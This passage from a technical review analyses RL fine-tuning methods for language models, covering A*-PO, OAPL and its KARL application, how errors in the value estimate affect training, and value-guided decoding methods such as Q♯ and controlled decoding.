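Another ablation varied β₁ from infinity, where V̂ is the mean reward, down to 1/8. Smaller values gave a higher loss at the start of training and a lower loss at the end. Training reward and MATH500 accuracy both improved as β₁ decreased, so the default of 1/2 was apparently not the best in this test. Brantley and colleagues suggest that values below 1/8 would make V̂ too high for the policy to reach, but the ablation didn't test them.

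The pattern in the loss follows from the size of β₂. If the policy makes an answer 22,000 times as likely, the log-ratio rises by 10, but with β₂ = 0.001 the first term of the loss changes by only 0.01. Unless the policy has moved very far, the loss is therefore close to (r − V̂)². If the current policy solves a prompt with probability q, the average of this is

q(1 − q) + (q − V̂)².

So a low loss indicates that V̂ is close to the current policy's pass rate, which may be quite different from V*. For example, suppose training raises the pass rate on a prompt from 0.5 to 0.9 and V̂ has no sampling error.

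| β₁ | V̂ | Loss at the start | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.717 | 0.297 | 0.124 |
| 1/8 | 0.913 | 0.421 | 0.090 |

This reproduces both observations. The formula also accounts for the fall in the loss as N grows, because the variance of V̂ adds to the average loss. The loss curves are consistent with V̂ varying less at larger N, but they can't show which β₁ estimates V* most accurately.

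### Leaving out unsolved prompts

The main results come from training on every prompt. In an ablation, Brantley and colleagues dropped prompts where all N reference answers were wrong, for N between 2 and 32. Small values of N removed the most prompts and saved the most time. For every N, MATH500 accuracy stayed close to the accuracy without filtering. With N = 8, filtering cut training time by 28% and gave the highest accuracy of any run in the ablation.

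The small effect on accuracy is understandable. An unsolved prompt has V̂ = 0, so a wrong answer to it has an advantage of 0 and the loss only holds that answer near its reference probability. While the policy keeps failing, training on the prompt uses computing time and produces almost no improvement. If the policy finds a correct answer, that answer gets an advantage of 1, the largest possible, and filtering out the prompt removes the chance to learn from it.

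### OAPL: the lagging model as the reference

Large-scale training often uses one copy of a model in a fast inference engine to generate answers and another in a trainer that updates the weights. The engine's copy is usually some updates behind, and even with identical weights, the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Nominally on-policy data is then off-policy. The usual remedy is to multiply each term of the training objective by a ratio of the two models' probabilities. These ratios can vary widely when the models differ, so developers often clip them or discard data.

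Ritter, Oertell and colleagues' method, OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy), avoids these ratios as corrections. Ritter and colleagues treat the engine's current copy as the reference policy, so the answers come from exactly the distribution that the formula for V* requires. The method repeats four steps:

1. Copy the trainer's weights to the inference engine.
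2. Generate a group of eight answers to each prompt with the engine, and store them with the engine's probabilities.
3. Compute V̂ from each group, and train on the same eight answers with the squared loss.
4. After L updates, discard the stored answers and return to step 1.

Discarding the old answers ensures that each V̂ comes from a single policy. Generation and training can run at the same time between synchronizations.

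OAPL penalizes the policy for moving away from the latest copy, but not for moving away from the original model. If each round reached its optimum exactly with a single coefficient β, the policy after T rounds would be proportional to π_0 · exp(T · r/β), where π_0 is the original model. This is the tilted policy for the original model with coefficient β/T, so repeated rounds can move the policy much further than one round would. V̂ also becomes easier to estimate on hard prompts as the engine's pass rate rises.

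Because OAPL estimates V̂ from the training answers themselves, if all eight answers to a prompt earn the same reward, V̂ equals that reward and every advantage is zero. A*-PO gives a large advantage to the first correct answer on a prompt that the reference never solved. In OAPL, that answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. With β₁ = 1, one correct answer out of eight gives V̂ = 0.195, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.805 and each wrong one has −0.195.

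### OAPL's results

For competition mathematics, Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a four-billion-parameter reasoning model, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. They set L = 50 and chose β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.001 from a search over β₁ = 1 or 5 and β₂ = 0.01 or 0.001. They compared their method with GRPO with corrective ratios, which also used eight answers per prompt and trained on data at most one iteration old.

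OAPL scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and BRUMO 2025 for Pass@1, Pass@5 and Pass@10. Each score is the highest accuracy a run reached, averaged over three training runs. Picking each run's best point inflates scores, especially when accuracy fluctuates. GRPO was less stable, so this choice probably didn't favor OAPL.

The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its output is, collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL. Ritter and colleagues attribute the difference to OAPL's infrequent synchronization and explicit KL penalty, and they think it explains why OAPL did better with several attempts per problem. On average, OAPL stayed ahead of GRPO up to 256 attempts. A further OAPL run with L = 100 also trained stably.

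The programming experiment used much older data. Ritter and colleagues started from the same 14-billion-parameter model as DeepCoder, an open coding model trained with a modified GRPO, and used DeepCoder's training problems. They generated eight answers per problem, dropped the problems with no correct answer, and made one pass through the rest. They then generated new answers to 4,000 randomly chosen problems and trained for four more passes. L was 418 updates.

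On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the OAPL model matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder at every number of attempts tested. The OAPL model had trained on about 200,000 answers, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder, or about 580,000 if the shorter answers used in part of DeepCoder's training are counted as half an answer each.

The evidence that OAPL needs fewer samples is stronger than the evidence for its small lead in accuracy. Ritter and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint after each of the last four passes and reported the best, which gives OAPL a slight advantage. They also could not reproduce the 60.6% that DeepCoder's developers had published; their own measurement was lower.

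### A larger application

*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks, applies OAPL to a model that answers questions by searching document collections. Databricks developed OAPL and KARL together, so the report is not an independent replication. The starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, sends each token through only part of its network. Developers have found such models hard to train stably with GRPO, but Databricks trained this one without using corrective ratios or discarding off-policy data.

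Each round used eight attempts per question, with separate coefficients for V̂ and the loss. Databricks removed questions that the model always or never answered correctly. After three rounds, the model's score on TREC-Biogen, a test of writing reports from biomedical papers, had risen from 66.0 to 85.0. A different model trained on BrowseComp-Plus, where the task is to identify something from scattered clues, improved from 44.7 to 59.6. The experiments compare OAPL with training on the answers of specialist models, but not with GRPO, so they show that OAPL works at this scale but not that it works better than GRPO.

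When the record of a search becomes too long, the model summarizes it, and Databricks splits the training data at these points. Every segment receives the reward of the whole search minus the V̂ of the original question. In the theory, the log-ratios of all the segments should add up to one optimal advantage divided by β. Fitting each of m segments to the full advantage instead makes the total m times as large, as if β₂ were m times smaller.

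*KARL* also has evidence about the assumption behind filtering, that training is unlikely to teach the model to solve questions the reference model can't. In the BrowseComp-Plus experiment, 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts became sometimes solvable after training, although none of them were in the training data. Some of this change is probably due to chance, since a question with a pass rate of 0.05 has a 44% chance of 16 failures in a row, and the untrained model would have a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 new attempts.

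### Public software and an outside test

Hugging Face's TRL, an open-source library for training language models, includes an experimental implementation of A*-PO called A2POTrainer. Its default sample size and coefficients match the paper's, but running it unchanged would not reproduce the published experiments. By default, it drops unsolved prompts, makes three passes through the data instead of 25, limits answers to 256 tokens and uses a learning rate 50 times as high. The documentation reports no training results, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the MATH results.

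A*-PO can exceed the reference policy's Pass@K for any fixed K. The documentation also states that it cannot, on the grounds that V̂ comes entirely from reference samples. But if the reference solves a prompt one time in a thousand, its Pass@8 on that prompt is 0.8%, while the tilted policy at a small β solves it almost every time. In the long-answer experiment, training with A*-PO raised Pass@32 from 42.50% to 50.83%. The tilted policy is still limited by the reference, since it gives no probability to answers that the reference could never produce.

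The main outside test of OAPL's loss is less favorable. In *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with groups of four answers. They tried β = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 with data up to 32 updates old, and at small β the entropy collapsed and accuracy fell. With data up to 256 updates old, training either collapsed or became erratic. A variant that replaces V̂ with the group's mean reward minus β remained stable in the same tests.

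These runs are consistent with the stability that Ritter and colleagues observed, because Sakhi and colleagues used a single β for both V̂ and the loss. With β = 0.001, a correct answer in a mixed group of four has a target log-ratio of at most log 4, or 1.4, while a wrong answer has a target near −1,000. With β₁ = 1 for V̂ and β₂ = 0.001 for the loss, a correct answer in an evenly split group has a target of 380. Sakhi and colleagues also appear to have trained on only 16 answers per update, compared with 128 in the mathematics experiments of Ritter and colleagues, which may have added to the instability. Their results suggest that the second coefficient, which is not part of the derivation of the loss, may be essential to OAPL's stability. Sakhi and colleagues attribute its benefit to a more cautious training target.

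## When an error in the estimate changes the trained policy

The squared loss uses V̂ as a fixed number for each prompt. Whether an error in V̂ changes the trained policy depends mainly on the source of the training answers. If they come from the policy being updated, the error cancels on average and only adds noise. If they come from an older policy or a fixed dataset, the error can change the policy that training converges to.

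### Why the error cancels on-policy

Let ε be the error V̂ − V*, so an underestimate has a negative ε, and let μ be the policy that generated the training answers. Since r − V* equals β log(π*/π_ref), the loss on an answer is

(β log(π(y|x)/π*(y|x)) + ε)².

Training moves the model's weights against the gradient of this loss. The gradient of log π(y|x) with respect to the weights, written ∇log π, is called the score function, and it points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. Averaged over answers from μ, the gradient of the loss is

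2β · E_μ[β log(π/π*) · ∇log π] + 2βε · E_μ[∇log π].

The error appears only in the last term. If the current policy generated the answers, μ equals π and

E_π[∇log π] = Σ_y π · (∇π/π) = ∇ Σ_y π = ∇1 = 0,

because probabilities always sum to 1. The remaining term equals −2β times the gradient of the KL-regularized objective J(π). An on-policy update therefore improves that objective on average, whatever the value of V̂.

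This makes V̂ a baseline as in REINFORCE, which multiplies each answer's score function by its reward minus a baseline. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for a closely related squared loss, but caution that the baseline term averages to zero only when sampling is on-policy.

*Trajectory balance* (2022) proved the result for GFlowNets, networks that learn to generate objects with probability proportional to a reward, before researchers applied it to language models. *GFlowNets and variational inference* (2022) added that, on-policy, the squared loss and the KL divergence differ only in how they reduce the variance of the gradient. *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL* (2025) treats the scaled log-partition function as a global baseline, whereas REINFORCE usually estimates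 a local baseline from each batch.

### What the error does to the noise

The cancellation holds on average, but not for each sampled answer. If we ignore the small penalty term, each answer's score function is multiplied by r − V̂. The average of (r − V̂)² is the approximate loss given earlier, q(1 − q) + (q − V̂)², where q is the current policy's pass rate. If the score functions of all answers have about the same norm, this quantity measures the noise in the gradient, and the best baseline is q.

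An accurate V* can therefore be a poor baseline early in training. On a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, V* at β = 0.001 is 0.998. At the start of training, the average squared coefficient is 0.90 with V* as the baseline, compared with 0.09 for a baseline of 0.1. V* becomes the ideal baseline only when the policy reaches π*, where the loss is zero on every answer. With any other V̂, the updates at π* are still random, with size 2β|ε| times the length of the score function.

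In general, the best baseline also depends on the norms of the score functions. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) derives this baseline for off-policy updates with importance weights π/μ, which correct for sampling the answers from μ instead of π. In that setting, answers with large weights and large gradients dominate the baseline.

Noise can still slow training. Brantley and colleagues use the AdamW optimizer, which divides each update by a running measure of gradient size, so noisier gradients lead to smaller average steps.

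### Why one theorem depends on N and the other does not

Brantley and colleagues prove two guarantees for A*-PO. Theorem 2 covers log-linear policies, whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the prompt and answer, apart from normalization. It assumes one gradient step on each newly sampled answer. In the proof of their Lemma 3, the term containing V̂ − V* multiplies an answer's features minus their average under the current policy. This difference is the score function of a log-linear policy, so the term averages to zero. What remains is

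2β² · A(θ) · (θ − θ*),

where θ and θ* are the parameters of the current and the tilted policy, and A(θ) is the Fisher information matrix, the covariance of the score function. The gradient is zero at the tilted policy, regardless of V̂.

The bound in Theorem 2 doesn't depend on N. Apart from logarithmic factors, the final policy's shortfall in reward after T steps decreases as 1/√T. The bound would be the same if a developer set V̂ to 0 for every prompt. Theorem 2 doesn't require a minimum pass rate, and it doesn't use Lemma 5, so the gap in that lemma's proof doesn't affect it.

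The theorem requires λ, the smallest eigenvalue of A(θ), to stay above zero throughout training. Its bound also contains the term 1/(β²λ²T). At β = 0.001, this term falls below 1 only after a million steps, even if λ is 1. So although the theorem explains why an error in V̂ can be harmless, it doesn't guarantee the experimental results.

Theorem 1 covers more general policies and training procedures, and its bound contains a term that falls as N^(−1/4). To halve this term, a developer needs 16 times as many reference answers. The exponent comes from the following argument:

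1. When V̂ is wrong, even the tilted policy has a loss of (V̂ − V*)² on every answer. By Lemma 5, this is of order 1/N.
2. The training procedure guarantees that the learned policies' average loss is at most this amount plus terms that vanish with T.
3. The average square of β log(π/π*) is therefore also of order 1/N, apart from those terms.
4. A measure of the policy class's complexity, the decoupling coefficient, converts this into a bound on KL(π‖π*). The conversion takes a square root, which gives 1/√N.
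5. Pinsker's inequality bounds the loss of reward by a constant times the square root of the KL divergence, which gives N^(−1/4).

This argument uses only the size of the loss, so a cancellation in the gradient can't improve its bound. Theorem 1 also covers procedures that refit the policy to all past answers. Most of those answers came from earlier policies, so the cancellation doesn't apply. The N^(−1/4) term is an upper bound for this wider class, so it isn't evidence that A*-PO with new answers loses reward at that rate.

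### When the cancellation fails

Off-policy, the average score function is E_μ[∇log π] = −∇KL(μ‖π). This average is zero when μ and π are equal, because the divergence is at its minimum there. When the two policies are close, it grows roughly in proportion to the distance between them.

Making several updates on one batch creates a small distance between the policy being trained and the one that sampled the answers. Brantley and colleagues sample 256 answers at a time and split them into two mini-batches of 128. The first update is on-policy, and the second uses answers from a policy that is one update old. They sample at temperature 1 without truncation, so the answers come from the model's own distribution, apart from small numerical differences between the generating and training software. Their experiments are therefore close to the case where the error cancels.

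With stale answers or offline data, the distance can be large. Ritter and colleagues train on answers up to about 400 updates old. If V̂ is too low, the error term raises the log-probability of every stored answer, right or wrong, as supervised training on the old policy's output would. If V̂ is too high, the error term lowers them all. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives the same error term for any fixed V̂ that does not depend on the answer being scored.

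The same effect appears in related work on policy gradients. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline below a group's mean reward makes the trained policy also imitate an older policy's answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes this imitation as a form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to answers for which there is data.

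Multiplying each term by π/μ restores the cancellation, because E_μ[(π/μ) · ∇log π] is zero. But the ratios add variance, which the squared loss was meant to avoid. Clipping the ratios breaks the cancellation again. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), which limits the ratios, a negative baseline discourages the policy from moving far from μ, and a positive one makes it more deterministic.

Dividing each answer's loss by its length lets an error in V̂ bias the update even on-policy. Zhang shows that the error term is proportional to ε times the gradient of the average of 1/length, which is generally not zero. If V̂ is too low, every answer gets some undeserved credit, and short answers get more of it per token, so the policy shifts toward shorter answers. An overestimate shifts it toward longer ones.

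### A value computed from the training answers themselves

The cancellation also requires V̂ to be independent of the answer being scored. A*-PO meets this condition because it computes V̂ from separate reference answers. OAPL doesn't, because it computes V̂ from the same group of answers it trains on.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the effect is easy to calculate while the trainer and the inference engine have the same weights. Let D be the average increase in V̂ when one answer in the group changes from wrong to correct. The average update on the prompt has the same direction as with an independent V̂ but is 1 − D times as large. With a group of one, V̂ equals the answer's own reward, so D is 1 and the update is zero. Zhang notes this failure for single answers.

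With groups of eight, the remaining fraction of the update depends on the pass rate and on β₁, the coefficient used to compute V̂.

| Pass rate | Fraction left at β₁ = 1 | Fraction left at β₁ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.07 |

At β₁ = 0.001, a single correct answer raises V̂ to almost 1, so that answer gets almost no credit. Hard prompts therefore lose most of their training signal. At β₁ = 1, which Ritter and colleagues chose for mathematics, the loss of signal is modest and similar across prompts.

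### The policy that offline training reaches

Suppose a developer trains to convergence on a very large set of stored answers from μ, with the same β in the loss and in V*. If ε is not zero, the loss would be zero only if π(y|x) were π*(y|x) · exp(−ε/β) for every answer. These values sum to exp(−ε/β), not to 1, so no policy has zero loss. The best normalized policy follows in three steps:

1. Minimize the average loss with a Lagrange multiplier for the condition that probabilities sum to 1. For every answer, μ · (β log(π/π*) + ε) must equal the same constant c times π.
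2. Dividing by μ gives β log(π/π*) = −ε + c · π/μ.
3. When ε is small compared with β, normalization gives c ≈ ε/(1 + χ²(π*‖μ)).

If the stored answers come from the reference policy, the chi-squared divergence is CV² and π*/μ is w/Z. The minimizer is then approximately

log(π/π*) ≈ −(ε/β) · (1 − (w/Z)/(1 + CV²)).

If V̂ is too low, −ε is positive. Answers with w/Z below 1 + CV² become more likely than under π*, and answers above that threshold become less likely. Because w increases with the reward, the error shifts probability from high-reward to low-reward answers. In the earlier four-answer example with β = 0.5, an underestimate of 0.1 makes the best answer about 9% less likely, the second-best 7% more likely, and the two worst 15% more likely.

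Larger errors can distort the trained policy much more. On the earlier prompt with a pass rate of 0.1, V̂ is 0 for 43% of samples of eight answers. The next table compares the tilted policy with the offline minimizer when V̂ is 0 and the training set contains reference answers in their true proportions.

| β | Pass rate of π* | Pass rate of the minimizer with V̂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 29% |
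| 0.1 | 99.96% | 56% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 97% |

With V̂ = 0, a wrong answer has a target log-ratio of 0, so the loss pulls wrong answers toward their reference probability. This conflicts with making correct answers more likely. At β = 0.001, the target for correct answers is so high that it mostly outweighs the target for wrong answers. With on-policy updates and the same V̂, the tilted policy would still be the point where the average gradient is zero.

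Overestimates cause a different problem in offline training. If V̂ is too high by ε, the loss on commonly sampled answers is lowest when each has exp(−ε/β) times its probability under π*. Moving the remaining probability to answers that μ almost never produces barely raises the loss, and in the full space of possible texts, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero this way. For example, an overestimate equal to β would move 63% of the probability to answers about which the data contain almost no information.

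A real network can't move probability so freely, because its answers share parameters and training stops early. Still, underestimates keep the policy near the data, while overestimates move it further away. The Jensen bias makes the estimate too low, which is the less dangerous error, although it reduces the reward.

### Two coefficients that do not match

A*-PO and OAPL use a much larger coefficient for V̂ (β₁) than for the loss (β₂), so V̂ is wrong for the loss even without sampling error. For a prompt with a pass rate of 0.5 and β₂ = 0.001, the target log-ratio is each estimated advantage divided by β₂.

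| β₁ | V̂ | Target log-ratio, correct answer | Target log-ratio, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 380 | −620 |
| 0.001 | 0.9993 | 0.693 | −999.3 |

Correct answers have half of the reference probability, so a policy can at most double their total probability. Doubling it gives a log-ratio of log 2, or 0.693, which is the target when β₁ and β₂ are equal. No policy can reach a log-ratio of 380 for all correct answers at once. A single long answer could reach it if its reference probability were below exp(−380), but only by taking probability from the others.

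The mismatch has the same effect as deliberately underestimating the optimal value by 0.379, or 379 times β₂. In on-policy training, it doesn't change the average gradient, so the optimum is still the tilted policy for β₂ = 0.001. Even in offline training, it would barely change the pass rate at convergence, because the total probability of wrong answers is about 10^−434 under the tilted policy and about 10^−270 under the offline minimizer.

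Training stops long before such numbers matter. After training on MATH, the A*-PO models had a KL divergence of at most 0.082 from the reference. Multiplying this by β₂ gives a penalty of less than 0.0001, while rewards are 0 or 1. If the reported figure is an average per token, a 1,000-token answer would have a log-ratio of about 82 and a penalty of 0.08, which is still small. In practice, the update is close to (r − V̂) · ∇log π, so A*-PO behaves like REINFORCE with a fixed baseline for each prompt. V̂ mainly affects the noise in the updates, not the policy that training moves toward.

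In OAPL, V̂ has a larger role because the answers are stale. For a prompt with pass rate p under μ, ignoring the penalty, the average update is proportional to

Cov_μ(r, ∇log π) + (p − V̂) · E_μ[∇log π].

The covariance term makes correct answers more likely relative to wrong ones. The other term pulls the policy toward the stored answers if V̂ is below p, and pushes it away from them if V̂ is above p. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that, for right-or-wrong rewards, raising the baseline from p to p + δ lowers the weight on each correct answer by δ and strengthens the push against each wrong one by δ.

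V* is never below the reference policy's mean reward, so even an exact V* pushes the policy away from the stored answers at first. For p = 0.5, the factor p − V̂ is −0.12 at β₁ = 1 and −0.499 at β₁ = 0.001, so the larger β₁ weakens the push by a factor of about four. The penalty balances the push only when β₂ · KL(μ‖π) equals V̂ − p. At β₂ = 0.001, this requires a divergence of 120 for β₁ = 1 and 499 for β₁ = 0.001. The push gives a mechanism for the instability that Sakhi and colleagues observed with a single small β. Their stable variant sets the baseline to the group's mean reward minus β, which makes the factor positive.

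The push away from the data is correct when the full penalty applies, because the penalty eventually stops it at π*. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* shows that π* is a stationary point only if the off-policy baseline equals the optimal value when the policy is π*. Tang and colleagues' baseline, which averages reward minus the scaled log-ratio over the stored answers, automatically satisfies this condition. In a small simulation with data from the reference policy, their method converged to π*, while a policy gradient with an ordinary mean-reward baseline and a standard KL penalty did not.

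### Comparison with the reported effects of N and β₁

If V̂ acts as a baseline in A*-PO, a larger N should help by reducing the variance of V̂, and the benefit should level off once most of that variance is gone. The next table gives the average squared coefficient of the score function for a prompt that the reference policy and the current policy each solve half the time, with β₁ = 1/2.

| N | Average of (r − V̂)² |
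|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.399 |
| 4 | 0.335 |
| 8 | 0.311 |
| 32 | 0.300 |
| Unlimited | 0.297 |

Sampling eight answers instead of one removes 93% of the excess noise. This agrees with Brantley and colleagues' ablation, in which accuracy levelled off at about N = 8. Unlike their explanation, the one based on noise doesn't depend on the reference model's Pass@K, so it predicts a plateau near eight even if the trained model's accuracy equals, say, the reference model's Pass@32.

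Accuracy improved as β₁ fell from infinity to 1/8, but lower noise may explain only part of the improvement. For a fixed baseline, the noise over a whole training run is lowest when V̂ equals the average pass rate during that run. On the earlier prompt, whose pass rate starts at 0.5, V̂ is 0.717 at β₁ = 1/2 and 0.913 at β₁ = 1/8. The higher value is the better baseline only if the pass rate averages more than 0.815 over training. That is possible after 25 passes through the same questions, but the 3B model's accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 50.8% to 66.2%.

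On-policy, the policy doesn't have to reach V̂, so any harm from values of β₁ below 1/8, which Brantley and colleagues suspect, would come from noise. For a prompt with a current pass rate of 0.5, a baseline of 1 gives an average squared coefficient of 0.5, the same as estimating V̂ from one answer. Adding the same constant to every V̂ could test the baseline explanation. With new answers at each update, this should change the speed and steadiness of training but not the policy that training approaches. With stale answers, it should also change how far the policy moves from the data.

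## Guiding decoding with the value of partial answers

A*-PO and OAPL update the model's weights. Value-guided decoding instead adjusts the reference model's token probabilities during generation, which requires the optimal value of every partial answer, or prefix.

### The value of a prefix

Let s be a prompt together with the answer so far, a the next token, and sa the prefix with that token appended. The value V*(s) is the highest expected reward minus remaining KL penalty that any policy can reach from s onward. The KL divergence between two policies' answers is the sum of the divergences between their next-token distributions, averaged over answers from the first policy. The penalty therefore splits into one charge per token, and each choice of token is a small version of the original problem in which token a earns V*(sa). The solution is the soft Bellman equation,

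V*(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · exp(V*(sa)/β),

with V* equal to the reward r once the answer is complete.

Solving this equation backward over all possible texts would be impossible, but the recursion collapses:

1. Divide by β and exponentiate. The left side becomes exp(V*(s)/β), and the right side becomes the average of exp(V*(sa)/β) over the reference model's next token.
2. Apply the same equation to exp(V*(sa)/β). The right side is now an average over the reference model's next two tokens.
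3. Continue until the answer ends, where V* is r. The right side is then the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of s.

Taking the logarithm again gives Theorem 2.2 of Zhou and colleagues, which they credit to earlier work on planning and diffusion models:

V*(s) = β log Z(s), where Z(s) = E_ref[exp(r/β) | s].

The first step holds only if transitions are deterministic, as Gao requires. If a tool returns random results, the value of a token is the average of V* over those results. This average comes between the logarithm and the exponential, so they no longer cancel. Suppose a tool flips a fair coin that sets the reward to 1 or 0. No policy can influence the coin, so the value just before the flip is 0.5. The log-mean-exp formula at β = 0.1 gives 0.93, which would be correct if the policy could influence the flip, subject to the KL penalty.

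### The next-token rule

The tilted policy gives each complete answer its reference probability times exp(r/β)/Z(x). Adding this up over all answers that begin with the prefix s gives π_ref(s|x) · Z(s)/Z(x). Dividing the result for sa by the result for s gives the probability of the next token:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · Z(sa)/Z(s).

The decoding rule multiplies each token's reference probability by Z(sa), the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions after that token, and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to adding log Z(sa) to the token's logit, the model's unnormalized log-probability. Sampling token by token with this rule produces complete answers with exactly the tilted policy's probabilities, because the intermediate factors cancel.

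Cohen and colleagues also test how much of this correction they can keep without using context. They average exp(r/β), rather than r itself, for each token over many prompts and positions, take the logarithm, and add the resulting fixed vector at every step. This method can be exact only if the ideal correction is the same after every prefix, apart from a constant.

The rule also lets us compute values from an already trained model. For any prefix, β times the log-ratio of the tilted policy to the reference equals V*(s) − V*(x). *W2S-AlignTree* (2025) uses this identity to score prefixes in a tree search. It therefore targets the log-mean-exp value without sampling completions, but the scores become less accurate the further the trained model is from its optimum.

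### The cost of fresh rollouts

A direct implementation would sample new completions, called rollouts, at every position to estimate Z(sa) for each candidate token. Rollouts for a 1,000-token answer would average about 500 tokens. With 20 candidate tokens per position and eight rollouts for each, the reference model would have to generate 80 million tokens for one answer.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) reduces this computation by working in blocks of 192 tokens, with eight candidates and eight rollouts for each. It uses no external reward. Its target is the reference distribution raised to the fourth power and renormalized, which is the tilted policy when the reward is the answer's log-probability and β = 1/3. The method averages the exponentiated quantity, so it belongs with the log-mean-exp estimators. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it raises accuracy from 49.6%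 to 75.8% and takes an average of 0.22 minutes per problem, compared with 2.5 minutes for an earlier sampler with the same target. A majority vote over 16 ordinary answers reaches 78.9%.

The next-token rule uses Z rather than its logarithm, so the average over rollouts is an unbiased estimate of each token's factor. But the rule then divides the factors by their estimated total, and this ratio is biased. Ji and colleagues prove that the bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts, leaving out their correction for the bias still lowers accuracy by 4.29% on average.

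### Learning the reward distribution

Zhou and colleagues' method, Q♯, moves the rollouts to a training stage. A network receives a prefix and a candidate token, and predicts the distribution of rewards that the reference model would earn by finishing the answer. For right-or-wrong rewards, the prediction is a single pass rate p̂, and the loss for an observed reward r is the cross-entropy

−r · log p̂ − (1 − r) · log(1 − p̂).

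For other rewards, the network divides the range into bins and predicts a probability for each. The loss is the negative log probability it gave to the bin containing the observed reward.

On average, this loss is lowest when the prediction equals the true distribution. One completion per prefix can therefore be enough if the network learns from many similar prefixes. Computing V̂ from that one completion would give the full one-sample Jensen bias. Q♯ largely avoids this bias because it uses the network to pool rewards from many prefixes before applying the exponential or the logarithm. The network can still be wrong about prefixes unlike those in its training data.

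To cover the right prefixes, Q♯ collects data in rounds:

1. The current guided policy writes the answer up to a random position.
2. The reference model finishes the answer, and a checker scores it.
3. Every prefix from that position onward receives the final reward as its label.
4. A new network trains on the data from all rounds, and its predictions define the next guided policy.

The guided policy writes the start of each answer because it reaches prefixes that the reference model alone would rarely write. The reference model must then complete the answer, because Z(s) is an average over the reference model's completions. In the first round there is no guidance, so the reference model writes the whole answer.

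Zhou and colleagues collect 16 answers per training question and stop after two rounds, when performance no longer improves. They drop questions whose answers are all right or all wrong. As with filtering in A*-PO, this inflates the apparent pass rate of hard questions. The network is a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. During generation, it evaluates only the 20 most likely tokens, in one extra pass.

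Because this training does not involve β, the same network works for any β. For 0/1 rewards, the factor for each token is 1 − p̂ + p̂ · exp(1/β). If the network predicts a distribution over reward bins, the factor is the average of exp(r/β) under that distribution. *PITA* (2025) uses the same log-mean-exp value for preference-guided decoding.

### Controlled decoding uses the mean reward

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that looks almost the same. It also leaves the reference model frozen and trains a second network on prefixes. That network learns only the mean reward of the reference model's completions, using a squared loss, and the method multiplies each token's probability by exp(mean/β).

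This rule is optimal for a different problem, in which the policy chooses one token under a KL penalty and the reference model writes the rest. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is more restrictive than the one for whole answers. Zhang shows that the token-level rule produces the tilted policy only if the sum of c(s) over an answer's prefixes s is the same for every answer. Here c(s) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(A/β) over the reference model's next token, where A is the token's mean reward minus the prefix's mean reward.

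Otherwise, controlled decoding gives an answer a probability proportional to its tilted probability times exp(−Σc/β). The term c(s) is large where a good choice of token matters a great deal, so the rule disfavors answers that pass through such points.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small tree. The left branch always pays 0.1. In the right branch, the reference model reaches a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise earns 0. At β = 0.1, the exact value of the right branch is

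0.1 · log(0.05 · exp(10) + 0.95) = 0.70,

while the left branch is worth 0.10. The mean rewards are 0.05 and 0.10, so they favor the left. The next table gives the probability of going right if the reference model takes both branches equally often.

| Guide | Left value | Right value | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact log-mean-exp | 0.10 | 0.70 | 99.8% |
| Mean reward | 0.10 | 0.05 | 38% |
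| Eight rollouts, no success | 0.10 | 0 | 27% |
| Eight rollouts, one success | 0.10 | 0.79 | 99.9% |

At a 5% pass rate, eight rollouts contain no success 66% of the time. When that happens, the right formula makes the same mistake as the mean reward, but more strongly. One success is enough to reverse the decision, but a 95% chance of seeing one takes 59 rollouts. A network that has learned the 5% pass rate from other prefixes can make the decision without any rollouts.

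As β falls to zero, the mean-reward rule always goes left and earns 0.1, while the exact rule goes right and earns 1. Zhou and colleagues add that controlled decoding can end up further from the reference model. They give limiting KL divergences of log(1/p_L) for controlled decoding and log(1/p_R) for the exact rule, where p_L and p_R are the reference probabilities of the two branches. The second figure leaves out the log 20, or about 3.0, that comes from the choice inside the right branch. With it included, controlled decoding has the larger divergence only if the reference model goes left less than about 5% of the time.

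### What changes when rewards are 0 or 1

The reversal in the tree depends on the intermediate reward of 0.1. If every reward is 0 or 1, the optimal value rises with the pass rate, so the mean reward and the log-mean-exp value always rank tokens in the same order. The two measures still differ in how strongly they favor the better token.

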